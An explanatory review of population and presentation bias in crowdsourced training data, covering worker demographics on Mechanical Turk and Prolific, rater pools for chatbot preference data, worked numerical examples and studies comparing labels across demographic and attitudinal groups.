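# Population and presentation bias in crowdsourced training data, and whether task assignment can manage them

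## How crowdsourced training data is made and where the two biases enter

Crowdsourced training data is material that people label, rate, write or record on online platforms and that a machine-learning system learns from. A worker is anyone who does such a task, for pay or as a volunteer. A requester is the person or organisation that posts the task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Toloka and uses the results. On a typical task, a worker names the object in a photograph, marks a comment as offensive or harmless, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. The system learns from these judgements to make similar ones on cases that nobody has labelled, and developers hold back some of the labels to test how well it has learned.

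The labels are meant to represent somebody's judgement, often that of a much larger group than the workers. Population bias is the error that arises when the workers differ from that group in ways that affect the data. Presentation bias is the error that arises when a task's wording, order, layout, examples or suggested answers change workers' answers. Both can occur even when the workers are careful and honest.

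### One job, step by step

Suppose a news site wants a filter that catches offensive comments under its articles. (The site and its figures below are invented.) It has millions of old comments but can afford to label only a few thousand, so its staff must choose which ones. If they take only comments that readers have reported, the sample will contain a much higher proportion of insults than the site as a whole. This error comes from how the comments were selected, so it would remain even if every reader of the site labelled every comment in the sample, on a screen that did not influence their answers.

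Next, the site recruits workers by posting the task with a rate of pay and perhaps some conditions, such as country or a record of approved work. Workers who meet the conditions decide whether to take the job. Population bias enters at this stage. In *Position*, which applies the methods of survey research to labelling, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that this bias arises when people who are more likely to take the job are also more likely to give a certain label. Their example is a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in the bike lanes, who readily accepts a job labelling pictures of possible violations and then sees violations where others see none. Asking workers for their age and sex would not identify the cyclist.

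Eckman and colleagues also note that a survey ends when the questions run out, while labelling often continues until the worker chooses to stop. So each worker in the pool, meaning those who actually do the task, must be weighted by the amount of work they do. If fifty younger and fifty older people sign up, and each younger person labels four times as many comments as each older person, younger people make up 80% of the weighted pool.

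Presentation bias can begin when each worker then reads the instructions. Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the available options. The design of a task can interfere with any of these steps. If every example in the site's instructions contains a swear word, workers may take "offensive" to mean "contains swearing". Judging by how survey respondents behave, many workers will not open a link to read the definition. A worker who finds a comment slightly offensive can't report that if the only options are yes and no.

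The way a task is presented on screen can also influence the labels workers choose. One vicious comment can make the next look mild, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. Some requesters use pre-annotation, in which the worker sees a label suggested by a model and confirms or changes it. This saves time, but workers may trust the suggestion too much and accept its errors. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), who wrote a checklist of such effects for requesters, add that workers can lean towards the verdict they think other people have reached.

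The site will also mix in some gold tasks, which are comments with a preset correct answer, and drop workers who miss too many. This removes careless workers when the task is to label pictures of cats and dogs. But when the task is to label offensive comments, the preset answer is the opinion of whoever set it, so the check may remove people who simply disagree and can bias the pool of workers.

A few workers label each comment. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), the slides of a course for survey researchers, puts common practice at about three labels on each of thousands of items. Aggregation then combines each comment's labels into one. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes majority vote as the simplest method and still a widely used one. The site trains its filter on the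 comments and their combined labels. Unless somebody has kept records, this data doesn't show who the workers were or what their screens looked like.

### Judges and sources

In the news site's job, workers judge comments that already exist, so their backgrounds matter only if they change those judgements. In other jobs, workers produce the data themselves, for example by reading sentences aloud for a speech recogniser or writing questions to train a chatbot. *Investigating and Mitigating Biases in Crowdsourced Data* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for a research workshop, mentions audio for a voice assistant, for which a requester may want workers who are diverse in gender, age and native language.

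Whether workers serve as judges or sources affects what a requester can repair. If one worker's verdict on a comment is doubtful, a second worker can judge the same comment and the requester can compare their answers. A second speaker supplies a different recording, which cannot be used to check the first. If nobody with a Glasgow accent took part, the data will lack that accent however careful the other speakers are. A gap in the pool of sources therefore passes almost directly into the data, while the effect of a gap in the pool of judges has to be tested.

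Presentation affects sources too. If a task asks workers to write questions for a chatbot and shows three examples about cooking, they will probably write a lot of questions about food. Eckman and colleagues report that workers sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines, and that this can lead developers to overestimate how well a model performs. This probably happens because the test questions share the slant of the training questions. Some jobs combine the roles, so a worker may write a question and then rank the answers to it.

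### Where the terms come from

Both terms are older than their use for crowdsourcing. Population bias comes from research on social media. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review of the pitfalls of drawing conclusions from online traces, defines population biases as systematic distortions in demographics or other characteristics between the users in a dataset, or on a platform, and "some target population". The definition was meant for researchers who infer national opinion from Twitter, where earlier studies had found that men and city dwellers were over-represented, or from Pinterest, where women were.

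On that definition, a mismatch in make-up is itself a bias. A narrower definition is more useful for labels, so "population bias" here means the error that the mismatch causes in the data. That error can be zero even when the mismatch is large. For example, a pool with too many left-handed workers is a distorted sample of the public, but its labels are no worse unless left-handed people judge comments differently.

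The term "presentation bias" comes from research on the web. Baeza-Yates (2016), a computer scientist who works on web search, listed it in lecture slides as an interface bias, alongside position, ranking and social bias, and treated the subject at length in *Bias on the Web* (2018). Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) included it in a list of 23 kinds of bias in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. They took the term from Baeza-Yates's article and "population bias" from Olteanu and colleagues. They describe presentation bias as the result of how information is presented, giving the example that web users can click only on what they see, so content that isn't shown gets no clicks.

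That example is about exposure, which matters less in labelling because a worker usually has to answer for every comment that comes up. Exposure matters again when the list of options is long, since survey respondents tend not to read such lists to the end. The broader idea, that the same person may answer differently when the same item is displayed differently, is more relevant to labelling. Mehrabi and colleagues drew one link to crowdsourcing themselves, writing that ranking bias, the extra attention that top-placed results attract, affects crowdsourcing applications as well as search engines. Two years later, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves named population bias and presentation bias, in a parenthesis, as examples of what crowdsourced data collection can introduce, and cited those two reviews.

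Both biases fit categories that survey methodology already had. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that surveys and labelling both need answers that reflect each person's actual judgment and a set of people who represent the relevant population. The 2026 slides use a scheme called Total Survey Error, which separates errors of measurement (is the label correct?) from errors of representation (who labels?). As applied to labelling, the scheme also covers which items get a label. Population bias is an error of representation, and presentation bias is one of several kinds of measurement error, which also include misreading a comment or pressing the wrong button.

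Such slips are random error as long as they have no common direction, and collecting more labels reduces their effect. Suppose the site collects three labels on each of 1,000 comments and wants to know what share of the labels are "offensive". If the answers are independent, chance will typically move that share by about one percentage point. With a hundred times as many labels, chance will move it by about a tenth of a point. The extra labels don't reduce either bias, because they come from the same pool of workers and through the same screen.

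### The two errors in one sum

A simple decomposition keeps the two apart. Divide the workers into groups, by age for instance, and let the quantity of interest be the share of comments that people call offensive. Then:

pool's mean label − target mean = sum over groups of [(pool share − target share) × group mean] + average presentation shift

A group's pool share is the fraction of the labels that come from it, and its target share is its fraction of the target population, the people whose judgements the data should represent. The group mean is the rate at which its members call comments offensive when they see a reference version of the task. The average presentation shift is how far, on average, the version in use moves the pool's answers.

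Suppose younger workers call 30% of the site's comments offensive and older workers call 50% offensive. Half of the site's readers are younger and half are older, so the target mean is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40. Younger workers make up 80% of the pool, so the pool's mean is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. In the formula, the younger group contributes (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.30 = 0.09 and the older group contributes (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.50 = −0.15. The population bias is their sum, −0.06.

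Now suppose the wording of the question raises everyone's probability of saying yes by 0.05. The measured share becomes 0.39, which is almost exactly right. A requester who notices that the pool is too young and corrects only for that will end up further from the target than before.

| What the site corrects | Measured share | Error against 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| The pool only | 0.45 | +0.05 |
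| The wording only | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0 |

The figures were chosen so that the two errors have opposite signs. If the signs were the same, correcting either error would help. A requester who has measured only one error does not know which case applies, and a result that looks right is not evidence that both errors are small, since they may cancel out.

The population part of the sum can also be written as a covariance. Each group's pool share divided by its target share gives a representation ratio, here 1.6 for the younger workers and 0.4 for the older. The covariance of this ratio with the group means over the target population is again −0.06. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe this relationship in words, as a correlation. The covariance is zero if the pool shares match the target shares or if the group means are equal.

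The formula holds only if the younger people who take labelling jobs judge as other younger people do, which isn't true of anyone like the cyclist. The presentation shift may also differ between groups. If the wording moved younger workers by 0.10 and older workers not at all, the average shift would be 0.08 in the current pool and 0.05 in a balanced one, so changing the workers would also change the presentation bias.

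A correct average can also hide errors on single comments, and a filter learns from single comments. The same calculation works for one comment at a time, but with only about three labels per comment, it has little data to use. Eckman and colleagues accept this limitation. They think it matters more that the population's views are represented across the items as a whole than that the labels on each item reflect the population.

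Majority voting can amplify a bias in the worker pool. If every comment had the same 0.40 chance of drawing a "yes" from each worker, a majority of three would call 35% of comments offensive. If the chance were 0.34, a majority would call 27% offensive. Voting widens the gap between the two sets of workers from six points to about eight, and it lowers both results below the share of individual workers who objected.

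### Biased against what?

These calculations all subtract from a reference value, which was known to be 0.40 only because the example stipulated it. Olteanu and colleagues call data bias a relative concept because researchers usually assess it by comparing one sample with another. For labels, three standards could serve as the reference.

One standard for judging a label is the true answer. Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, no matter who labels the claim. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label on such a task as the sum of the item's true value and three sources of error, which are the item's difficulty, the worker's stable tendency, and noise that varies from one occasion to the next, such as the effect of tiredness. By this standard, a label that differs from the true answer is wrong, and the make-up of the worker pool matters only because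 it affects how often workers are wrong and in which direction.

For subjective tasks, the model replaces the single true label with one for each worker, which combines a shared reading of the item with that worker's own stable departure from it. For example, one worker calls the sentence "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two occasions, and another calls it inoffensive both times. Each would stand by their answer on review, so neither has made a mistake. A worker can still err by giving a label they would later reject.

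Whether a task has a single shared truth can be partly tested. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences in which workers had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Four workers labelled each pair and explained their labels, and two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Differences between the pairs accounted for most of the structured variation in who disagreed with the consensus (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 for differences between workers), and ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of such disagreement. This pattern favours a single shared truth. It is unclear how far the result extends to offensiveness, because judging what follows from a sentence is a different task, and four workers are a small sample for estimating how much workers differ. An analysis of disagreement would also miss the effect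 of the news site's loaded question, because a shift that moves everybody equally produces no disagreement.

The second candidate standard is the judgment of a target population. It depends on how many readers would find a comment offensive, even if there is no fact about whether the comment is offensive. The worked example uses this standard, and most discussion of representative workers applies to it. Someone has to specify the population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter concede in a footnote that they gloss over this, and ask whether the population is the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects. For the news site, it could be subscribers, the people who write comments, or the people whom the comments insult. The 2026 slides mention anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as safe, though they harm the people they are about. A perfect sample of the general public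 would reproduce that rating. The slides also say that expertise matters more than representativeness on niche tasks, which in effect returns to the first standard.

The third is a recorded range of views. The requester keeps every label, with some information about who gave it, rather than reducing the labels to a single verdict. An error is then a view that the people concerned hold but the record lacks, or a recorded view that came from how the screen presented the task. This requires less aggregation but more thorough collection. If three workers label each comment and 80% of the pool is younger, the chance that no older worker labels a given comment is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so about half of the site's comments would have no older view to record.

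Measuring presentation bias also requires a standard. The example measured the shift from a reference version of the task, but every version has some wording and order, and it is not obvious which one leaves people's judgement undisturbed. When a true answer exists, the better version is the one that yields more correct labels. Without a true answer, a requester can show that two versions give different results but can't tell which result is biased.

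### Managing bias instead of removing it

If the standard is open to dispute, perhaps the people who build the data should not settle it. In *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2021) argue that removing bias can do harm and that bias, properly handled, is information. In one of their examples, a search for pictures of nurses returns 870 women in the top 1,000 results. If the search engine evened out the numbers without telling the user, it would leave the user with a false idea of the profession. Demartini and colleagues would have the engine show the imbalance and offer a balanced ranking as an option. In their other example, a recommender system serves two groups of users who like different things, and one group makes up 90% of the total. If the system cannot tell the groups apart, splitting recommendations evenly disappoints most users half the time.

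They derived a five-step procedure from these cases: identify the bias, measure it, index it (store a description of it with the data), show it to the user, and let the user adjust for it. They restated this position in *Data Bias Management* (2023), again arguing that research should shift away from removing bias.

The nurse case is persuasive about hidden corrections but less helpful for the news site, because a search engine can show two rankings and let the user pick, while a filter has to publish a comment or hold it back. Turning the labels into a filter therefore means weighting the views of younger and older workers. If the labels are left alone, the younger workers get a weight of 80% only because they did 80% of the work. Keeping the labels separate, as Demartini and colleagues would want, postpones the decision until training and usefully makes it visible, but whoever trains the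 model still has to choose the weights. Eckman (2025), in a keynote talk to survey researchers, listed "What population do we weight to?" among the matters that need more research.

Postponement also works only if the views are in the data to begin with, which is a reason to act earlier. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves sort methods for improving crowdsourced data by whether they take effect before the task goes out (as with better instructions), while workers are doing it, or after all the answers are in (as with aggregation). Task assignment, which means deciding which worker answers which item and how many workers each item gets, belongs mainly to the middle stage. In a workshop proposal, Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues argue for intervening at that stage because corrections after collection can waste work that the requester has already paid for, and some faults may be impossible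 to fix by then.

Task assignment could reduce population bias, for example by sending the next comment to an older worker before the budget runs out. It is much less clear whether it could reduce the presentation bias from a loaded question, since every worker would read the same words. In their 2021 survey, Hettiachchi and colleagues do not make this distinction. They observe that requesters can identify biases and reduce them in steps such as aggregation, but leave to future research "how task assignment methods can proactively manage such biases".

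## Surveys of who does the labelling

A requester has to know who is in a pool of workers before correcting its skew. The longest public record of a labelling workforce covers Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. The record is still useful because many datasets in use came from that platform, and public figures for the platforms that remain open are much sparser.

### Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower

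*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) analyses 84,511 responses from 39,461 people to a short questionnaire posted on Mechanical Turk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. The questionnaire paid 5 cents, and each worker could answer it once every 30 days. About 75% of the workers lived in the United States, 16% in India and 1.1% in Canada, the third most common country. Women made up 51%. Sixty per cent of the workers were born after 1980, against 40% of working-age adults in the United States. The American workers on the platform had a median household income of about $47,000, against $57,000 nationally.

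Only 12.5% of the American workers lived in households with incomes above $100,000 a year, compared with 26.5% nationally. Such a gap biases the labels only if richer and poorer people would answer differently, and a survey of workers' demographics can't show whether they would.

The questionnaire was also a task that workers chose to take, so its sample could be skewed. Difallah and colleagues checked this using how often each worker came back. The odds of taking part were 1.46 times as high for Indian workers, so the researchers estimated India's true share at 10–14%. They found no link between participation and gender, income or household size.

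Difallah and colleagues estimated the size of the pool with a method that ecologists use to count animals. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the questionnaire. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of these (21%) had also answered in April. If every worker were equally likely to answer, the April group would be about 21% of the whole pool, which gives 13,410 workers. But keen workers tend to answer in both months, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. After allowing for differences in how keen workers were, the researchers estimated that the pool contained about 178,800 workers over the whole period, with only about 2,450 available at any moment.

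Their fitted curve implies that the most active tenth of those workers would supply a little over half of the responses. Turnover explains part of this concentration, since half of the workers left within about 400 days and someone who stayed for two months had few chances to answer. But the limit of one response every 30 days restricted the busiest workers. Most labelling tasks have no such limit, so the most active workers could do an even larger share of the work.

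The country mix was very different on CrowdFlower, a rival platform that later became part of Appen. Only 2.8% of its workers were American in a 2015 survey by Berg, cited in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2022). Posch and colleagues surveyed CrowdFlower workers in ten countries, starting in 2016, and repeated the survey eight months later. They kept 11,946 responses after removing people who failed attention checks. They found large differences between countries in who the workers were and how much the income mattered to them, but little change between the two dates. Their survey doesn't show the platform's overall country mix because they asked for the same number of responses from each country.

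Posch and colleagues think the platforms' payment methods probably explain the difference. Before 2019, Amazon paid money only to workers in the United States and India and gave everyone else gift cards. CrowdFlower left part of the payment process to partner websites, which gave workers elsewhere more options. Requesters who chose between the two platforms were therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, between largely different sets of countries.

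### Prolific

Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, is one of the platforms still open. It has more than 200,000 active participants according to one of its advertisements, *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, and more than 300,000 according to another, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*. These totals don't show who the participants are.

Individual studies give some idea of who does the labelling. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recruited 150 Americans through Prolific and 100 through Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. Both groups had about as many men as women, and most participants were white. The Mechanical Turk group was younger.

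An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, compared an American Prolific sample with the census and with a sample from the polling company Ipsos. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, so a requester who checked only those would have missed its differences in income and politics. Only about 6% of its members reported an income of $100,000 or more, and the sample averaged 2.83 on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, compared with 3.14 for the Ipsos sample.

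### How a pool becomes skewed

Some of the skew comes from who needs this kind of work. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that she turned to the platform in 2015 because illness forced her to work from home. Krista Pawloski, who wrote *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times, started in 2008 while on maternity leave. Two accounts are too few to generalise from, but they fit Kauffman's description of the people the work attracted, who included single parents, carers and people with disabilities.

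The requester then narrows the pool. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers published at seven research venues between 2020 and 2025, partly to find out how researchers choose workers. It found that researchers usually select for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other workers, whatever the task. Few methods match an item to people whose experience would help them judge it. Most of the studies focused on the Global North. The review identifies themes but doesn't count how many papers used each criterion. Its search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which would tend to bring in papers already critical of standard practice.

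The simplest way for requesters to restrict who labels their data is by country. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds against misinformation, reports that requesters on Prolific choose the number of workers, their country and one of three sampling methods. Lack of equipment can also exclude people. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable.

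Many requesters also demand a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted. Munir and colleagues argue that the threat of non-payment pushes workers, especially in the Global South, to guess what the requester wants instead of giving their own view. If so, an approval filter favours good guessers and, like the news site's gold tasks, may remove workers just for disagreeing.

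Attention checks can also change the country mix. Posch and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from each country over the two rounds, but after the checks, 1,497 American responses remained and only 877 Indonesian ones. Many of the rejected workers may well have been careless, and keeping their answers would not have been a good solution. Still, a requester who paid for equal numbers and didn't replace the rejected responses would have ended up with 1.7 American responses for every Indonesian one.

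In the survey by Difallah and colleagues, Americans made up about 45% of Mechanical Turk workers at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight UTC. If a job goes to whoever takes it first and fills up within an hour, it could draw on very different people depending on when the requester posts it. Posch and colleagues allowed for this by requesting separate batches of responses during working hours and in the evening.

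Finally, a few workers may do most of the labelling, which a headcount will not show. In an invented example, the news site wants three labels on each of 300 comments, and ten women and ten men sign up. Two of the men label 270 comments each, and everyone else labels 20.

| Workers | Comments labelled by each | Total labels | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women | 20 | 200 | 22% |
| 8 men | 20 | 160 | 18% |
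| 2 men | 270 | 540 | 60% |

Half of the workers are women, but women supply only 22% of the labels. The two busy men each skip only 30 comments, so at least 240 comments have a label from both. Whenever they agree on one of those, they form the majority and the third worker's answer makes no difference.

Balancing the labels by sex would not fix this. If one of the two busy workers were a woman, women would supply exactly half of the labels, but the same two people would still outvote everyone else whenever they agreed. One way to measure this concentration is to divide 1 by the sum of the workers' squared shares of the labels. The result is the number of equally busy workers that would produce the same concentration, which here is about 5 instead of 20.

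### Workers who rate language models

Chatbot developers train their models partly on people's choices between alternative answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents on six families of language models, up to September 2025, for what five companies had disclosed about this work. The most detailed descriptions of the workers date from 2022.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. By Chalkidis's account, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. The researchers selected applicants partly for agreeing with them about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. That screening brings the pool's judgements closer to the researchers' own, whatever the pool's demographic make-up.

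At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) used only workers in the United States. They recruited mainly on Mechanical Turk, where they picked the most prolific workers with its "master" qualification, and did not screen for agreement. The group was 68% white and split almost evenly between men and women. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Selecting the most prolific workers makes collection faster, but it also builds in the concentration that arose by accident in the example above.

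These workers wrote messages to the chatbot on any topic they liked, then chose the better of two replies. An all-American pool therefore influenced both the topics of the conversations and which replies were preferred. Workers in other countries could later rate the same replies, but this would not add questions the original workers had not asked.

A skewed pool of workers doesn't always leave gaps in coverage, though. Posch and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Pavlick and colleagues, who offered translation tasks on Mechanical Turk. Most of the people who accepted were in the United States or India, but they included enough bilingual workers to translate 13 languages quickly and accurately.

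The companies' later documents contain much less. Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI about hiring for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic stated for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but Chalkidis could not tell whether these included rating answers. Without even each group's share of the worker pool, an outsider cannot work out the population bias in these ratings.

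### What researchers report

Academic papers are only slightly more open. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-processing conferences and in a leading journal. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks. On a test set of 41 papers, the model matched the final human reading 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other.

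| Detail about the workers | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Nationality | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Number of items per worker | 16.4% | 25.2% |

The education figures overstate how often papers report education, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues automatically counted it as reported if a paper described its workers as experts. Among the tasks without expert workers, the figures are only about 4% and 16%. The search also favoured papers that mention labelling in the title or abstract, so reporting in the field as a whole may be worse. Researchers may have collected information that they didn't report, but readers can't use it.

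Readers need the number of items per worker (the last row) to judge how concentrated the labelling was. They can sometimes work it out from other details, but otherwise they can't tell whether twenty people shared a job equally or two of them did most of it.

Over the same period, the share of tasks given to crowdsourced workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share given to other identified groups, such as students and hired experts, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Surveys of crowdsourcing platforms therefore cover a shrinking part of research labelling. A pool of graduate students can be just as skewed, but no one surveys it as regularly.

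### When a model writes the answer

A demographic profile describes the account holder, so it is of little use if a language model wrote the answer. Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted about as often as there were open questions, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Earlier estimates they cite, from various platforms and tasks, range from about 21% to 46%.

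The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that a flagged answer came from a model. AI was probably not the only problem on Mechanical Turk, where about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses. This may mean that some of them were working together or that one person ran several accounts. In the second case, the age and sex listed on an account might not match the person who answered.

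These figures concern written answers, but most labelling consists of choosing an option. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of the flagged participants answered correctly, against 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, AI use is less of a threat to simple labels, but this may not last, because the survey took place before the general release of AI agents that can operate a web browser and choose the options themselves.

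Answers from a model can also hide differences between groups. In the earlier example, younger workers called 30% of the news site's comments offensive and older workers 50%. Suppose half of each group's answers now come from a model that labels 20% of the comments offensive. The measured rates become 25% and 35%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. A pool with the right balance of ages would then give 30% instead of the true 40%, and no adjustment for age could remove that error.

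## Comparisons of labels from different groups of workers

A skewed pool biases the labels only if different groups of workers label differently. Researchers test this by recording workers' traits along with their labels and comparing the labels across groups. The results depend heavily on the task. Workers' backgrounds visibly affect how they judge offensiveness, politeness or the safety of a chatbot's replies, but have little or no effect on how they judge the similarity of two words.

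### Offensiveness and politeness

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, in samples that matched the American population on sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 answers to four tasks. In one task, 262 workers each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), so each of the 1,500 comments received nearly nine ratings on average. Pei and Jurgens then used a regression to predict the ratings from the workers' gender, race, age and education. The regression had a separate baseline for each comment, so that a group would not look more sensitive just because it received nastier comments.

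Men's and women's ratings differed by only 0.02 points, well within chance. Black workers' ratings were 0.29 points higher than White workers', and those of workers aged 60 to 64 were 0.31 points higher than the youngest group's. Education made no clear difference here, but it mattered more in another task, where 506 workers rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. People with a college degree rated the same email 0.15 points less polite than people who had finished only high school, and every older age group rated the emails more polite than the youngest workers did.

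These gaps are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. A worker who is easily offended tends to be so across all 50 of their ratings, but the regression has no baseline for each worker, so it treats those ratings as independent evidence. If workers' personal leanings accounted for a tenth of the variation in ratings (an invented figure), the true margins of error would be about 2.4 times the published ones. The gap of 0.18 points between Black and Asian workers, which looks highly significant in the published results, could then be due to chance, although the gap for workers aged 60 to 64 would remain clear.

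Such gaps can depend on which ratings are sampled. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) reanalyzed 1,000 of the 13,036 offensiveness ratings and found an average of 1.77 for men and 1.58 for women. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), yet there is almost none in the full data.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores that the same comments had received in an earlier dataset. The earlier scores had a correlation of 0.66 with White workers' average ratings but only about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian workers. Pei and Jurgens inferred that most of the earlier workers had probably been White. The difference could also arise because fewer Black and Asian workers rated each comment, and averages of fewer ratings are noisier. In a sample that mirrors the American population,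 a White average for one comment rests on perhaps six ratings and a Black or Asian average on one or two. Given how little the workers agreed with each other, a correlation of 0.66 for six ratings would drop to about 0.5 for two and 0.4 for one, even if every group judged alike.

### Attitudes compared with demographics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured workers' beliefs as well as their demographics. They recruited 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords that insulted no group. The workers then answered questions about seven attitudes, such as support for unrestricted speech.

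The table shows how workers' traits related to how offensive they found the anti-Black posts. The first four associations are correlations, and the last two are differences between group averages in standard deviations. The right-hand column gives each as the share of the variation between workers that the trait accounts for.

| Trait | Association with rating anti-Black posts as offensive | Share of variation |
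|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.32 | about 2.5% |
| Being Black rather than White | 0.30 | about 1% |

Attitudes therefore predicted these ratings much better than gender or race did. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the workers were Black, and a small group can't account for much of the variation in a sample.

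Conservative workers found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal workers did, but found the swearing more offensive. About 59% of the workers were liberal and 29% conservative. If the news site drew on such a pool, its filter might be too strict on racism and too lenient on swearing by its readers' standards, while the overall share of offensive comments looked about right. Sap and colleagues had expected White workers to give the posts in African American English higher ratings than Black workers did, but found no significant difference in offensiveness ratings. Workers' racist beliefs were also only weakly correlated (0.09) with calling those posts racist.

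Three features of the study are reasons to discount the large correlations somewhat. The correlations use each worker's average over five posts, which smooths out much of the noise in single labels. The scale for racist beliefs includes the denial that racial inequality exists, and it isn't surprising that people who deny this see less racism in a post. The workers also filled in the scales after rating the posts, so the ratings may have influenced their answers. A second study by the same team, with 173 workers and 571 posts, came closer to ordinary labelling. The main attitudes had effects in the same directions, but several of these effects were only marginally significant.

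Even allowing for this, a requester who balances a pool of workers by race and gender may leave it skewed in the beliefs that most affect the labels.

### Chatbot safety and preferences

Most datasets have too few labels per item to compare groups on a single item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more. In one part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Because everyone judged every conversation, differences between groups can't be due to the groups receiving different items. The researchers dropped 19 workers for poor work and kept 104, recruited to give a balance of ages and ethnic groups.

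*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from these data in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black workers, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White workers. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 61 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably wider than in a typical one.

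Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 workers together using multilevel models, which can allow for each worker's own leanings and each conversation's content. This avoids the main weakness of the POPQUORN regressions. They found that race, gender and age mattered in combination, with strong effects among groups such as South Asian and East Asian women, and that group differences varied in size with the severity of the harm in a conversation.

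Professional background mattered too. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In almost all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. A demographically representative crowd might well have disagreed with the experts just as often.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people over model answers. The participants, who were recruited through Prolific and born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, received up to four replies from different models, and rated them on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender, but as a whole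 it is disproportionately White, Western and educated.

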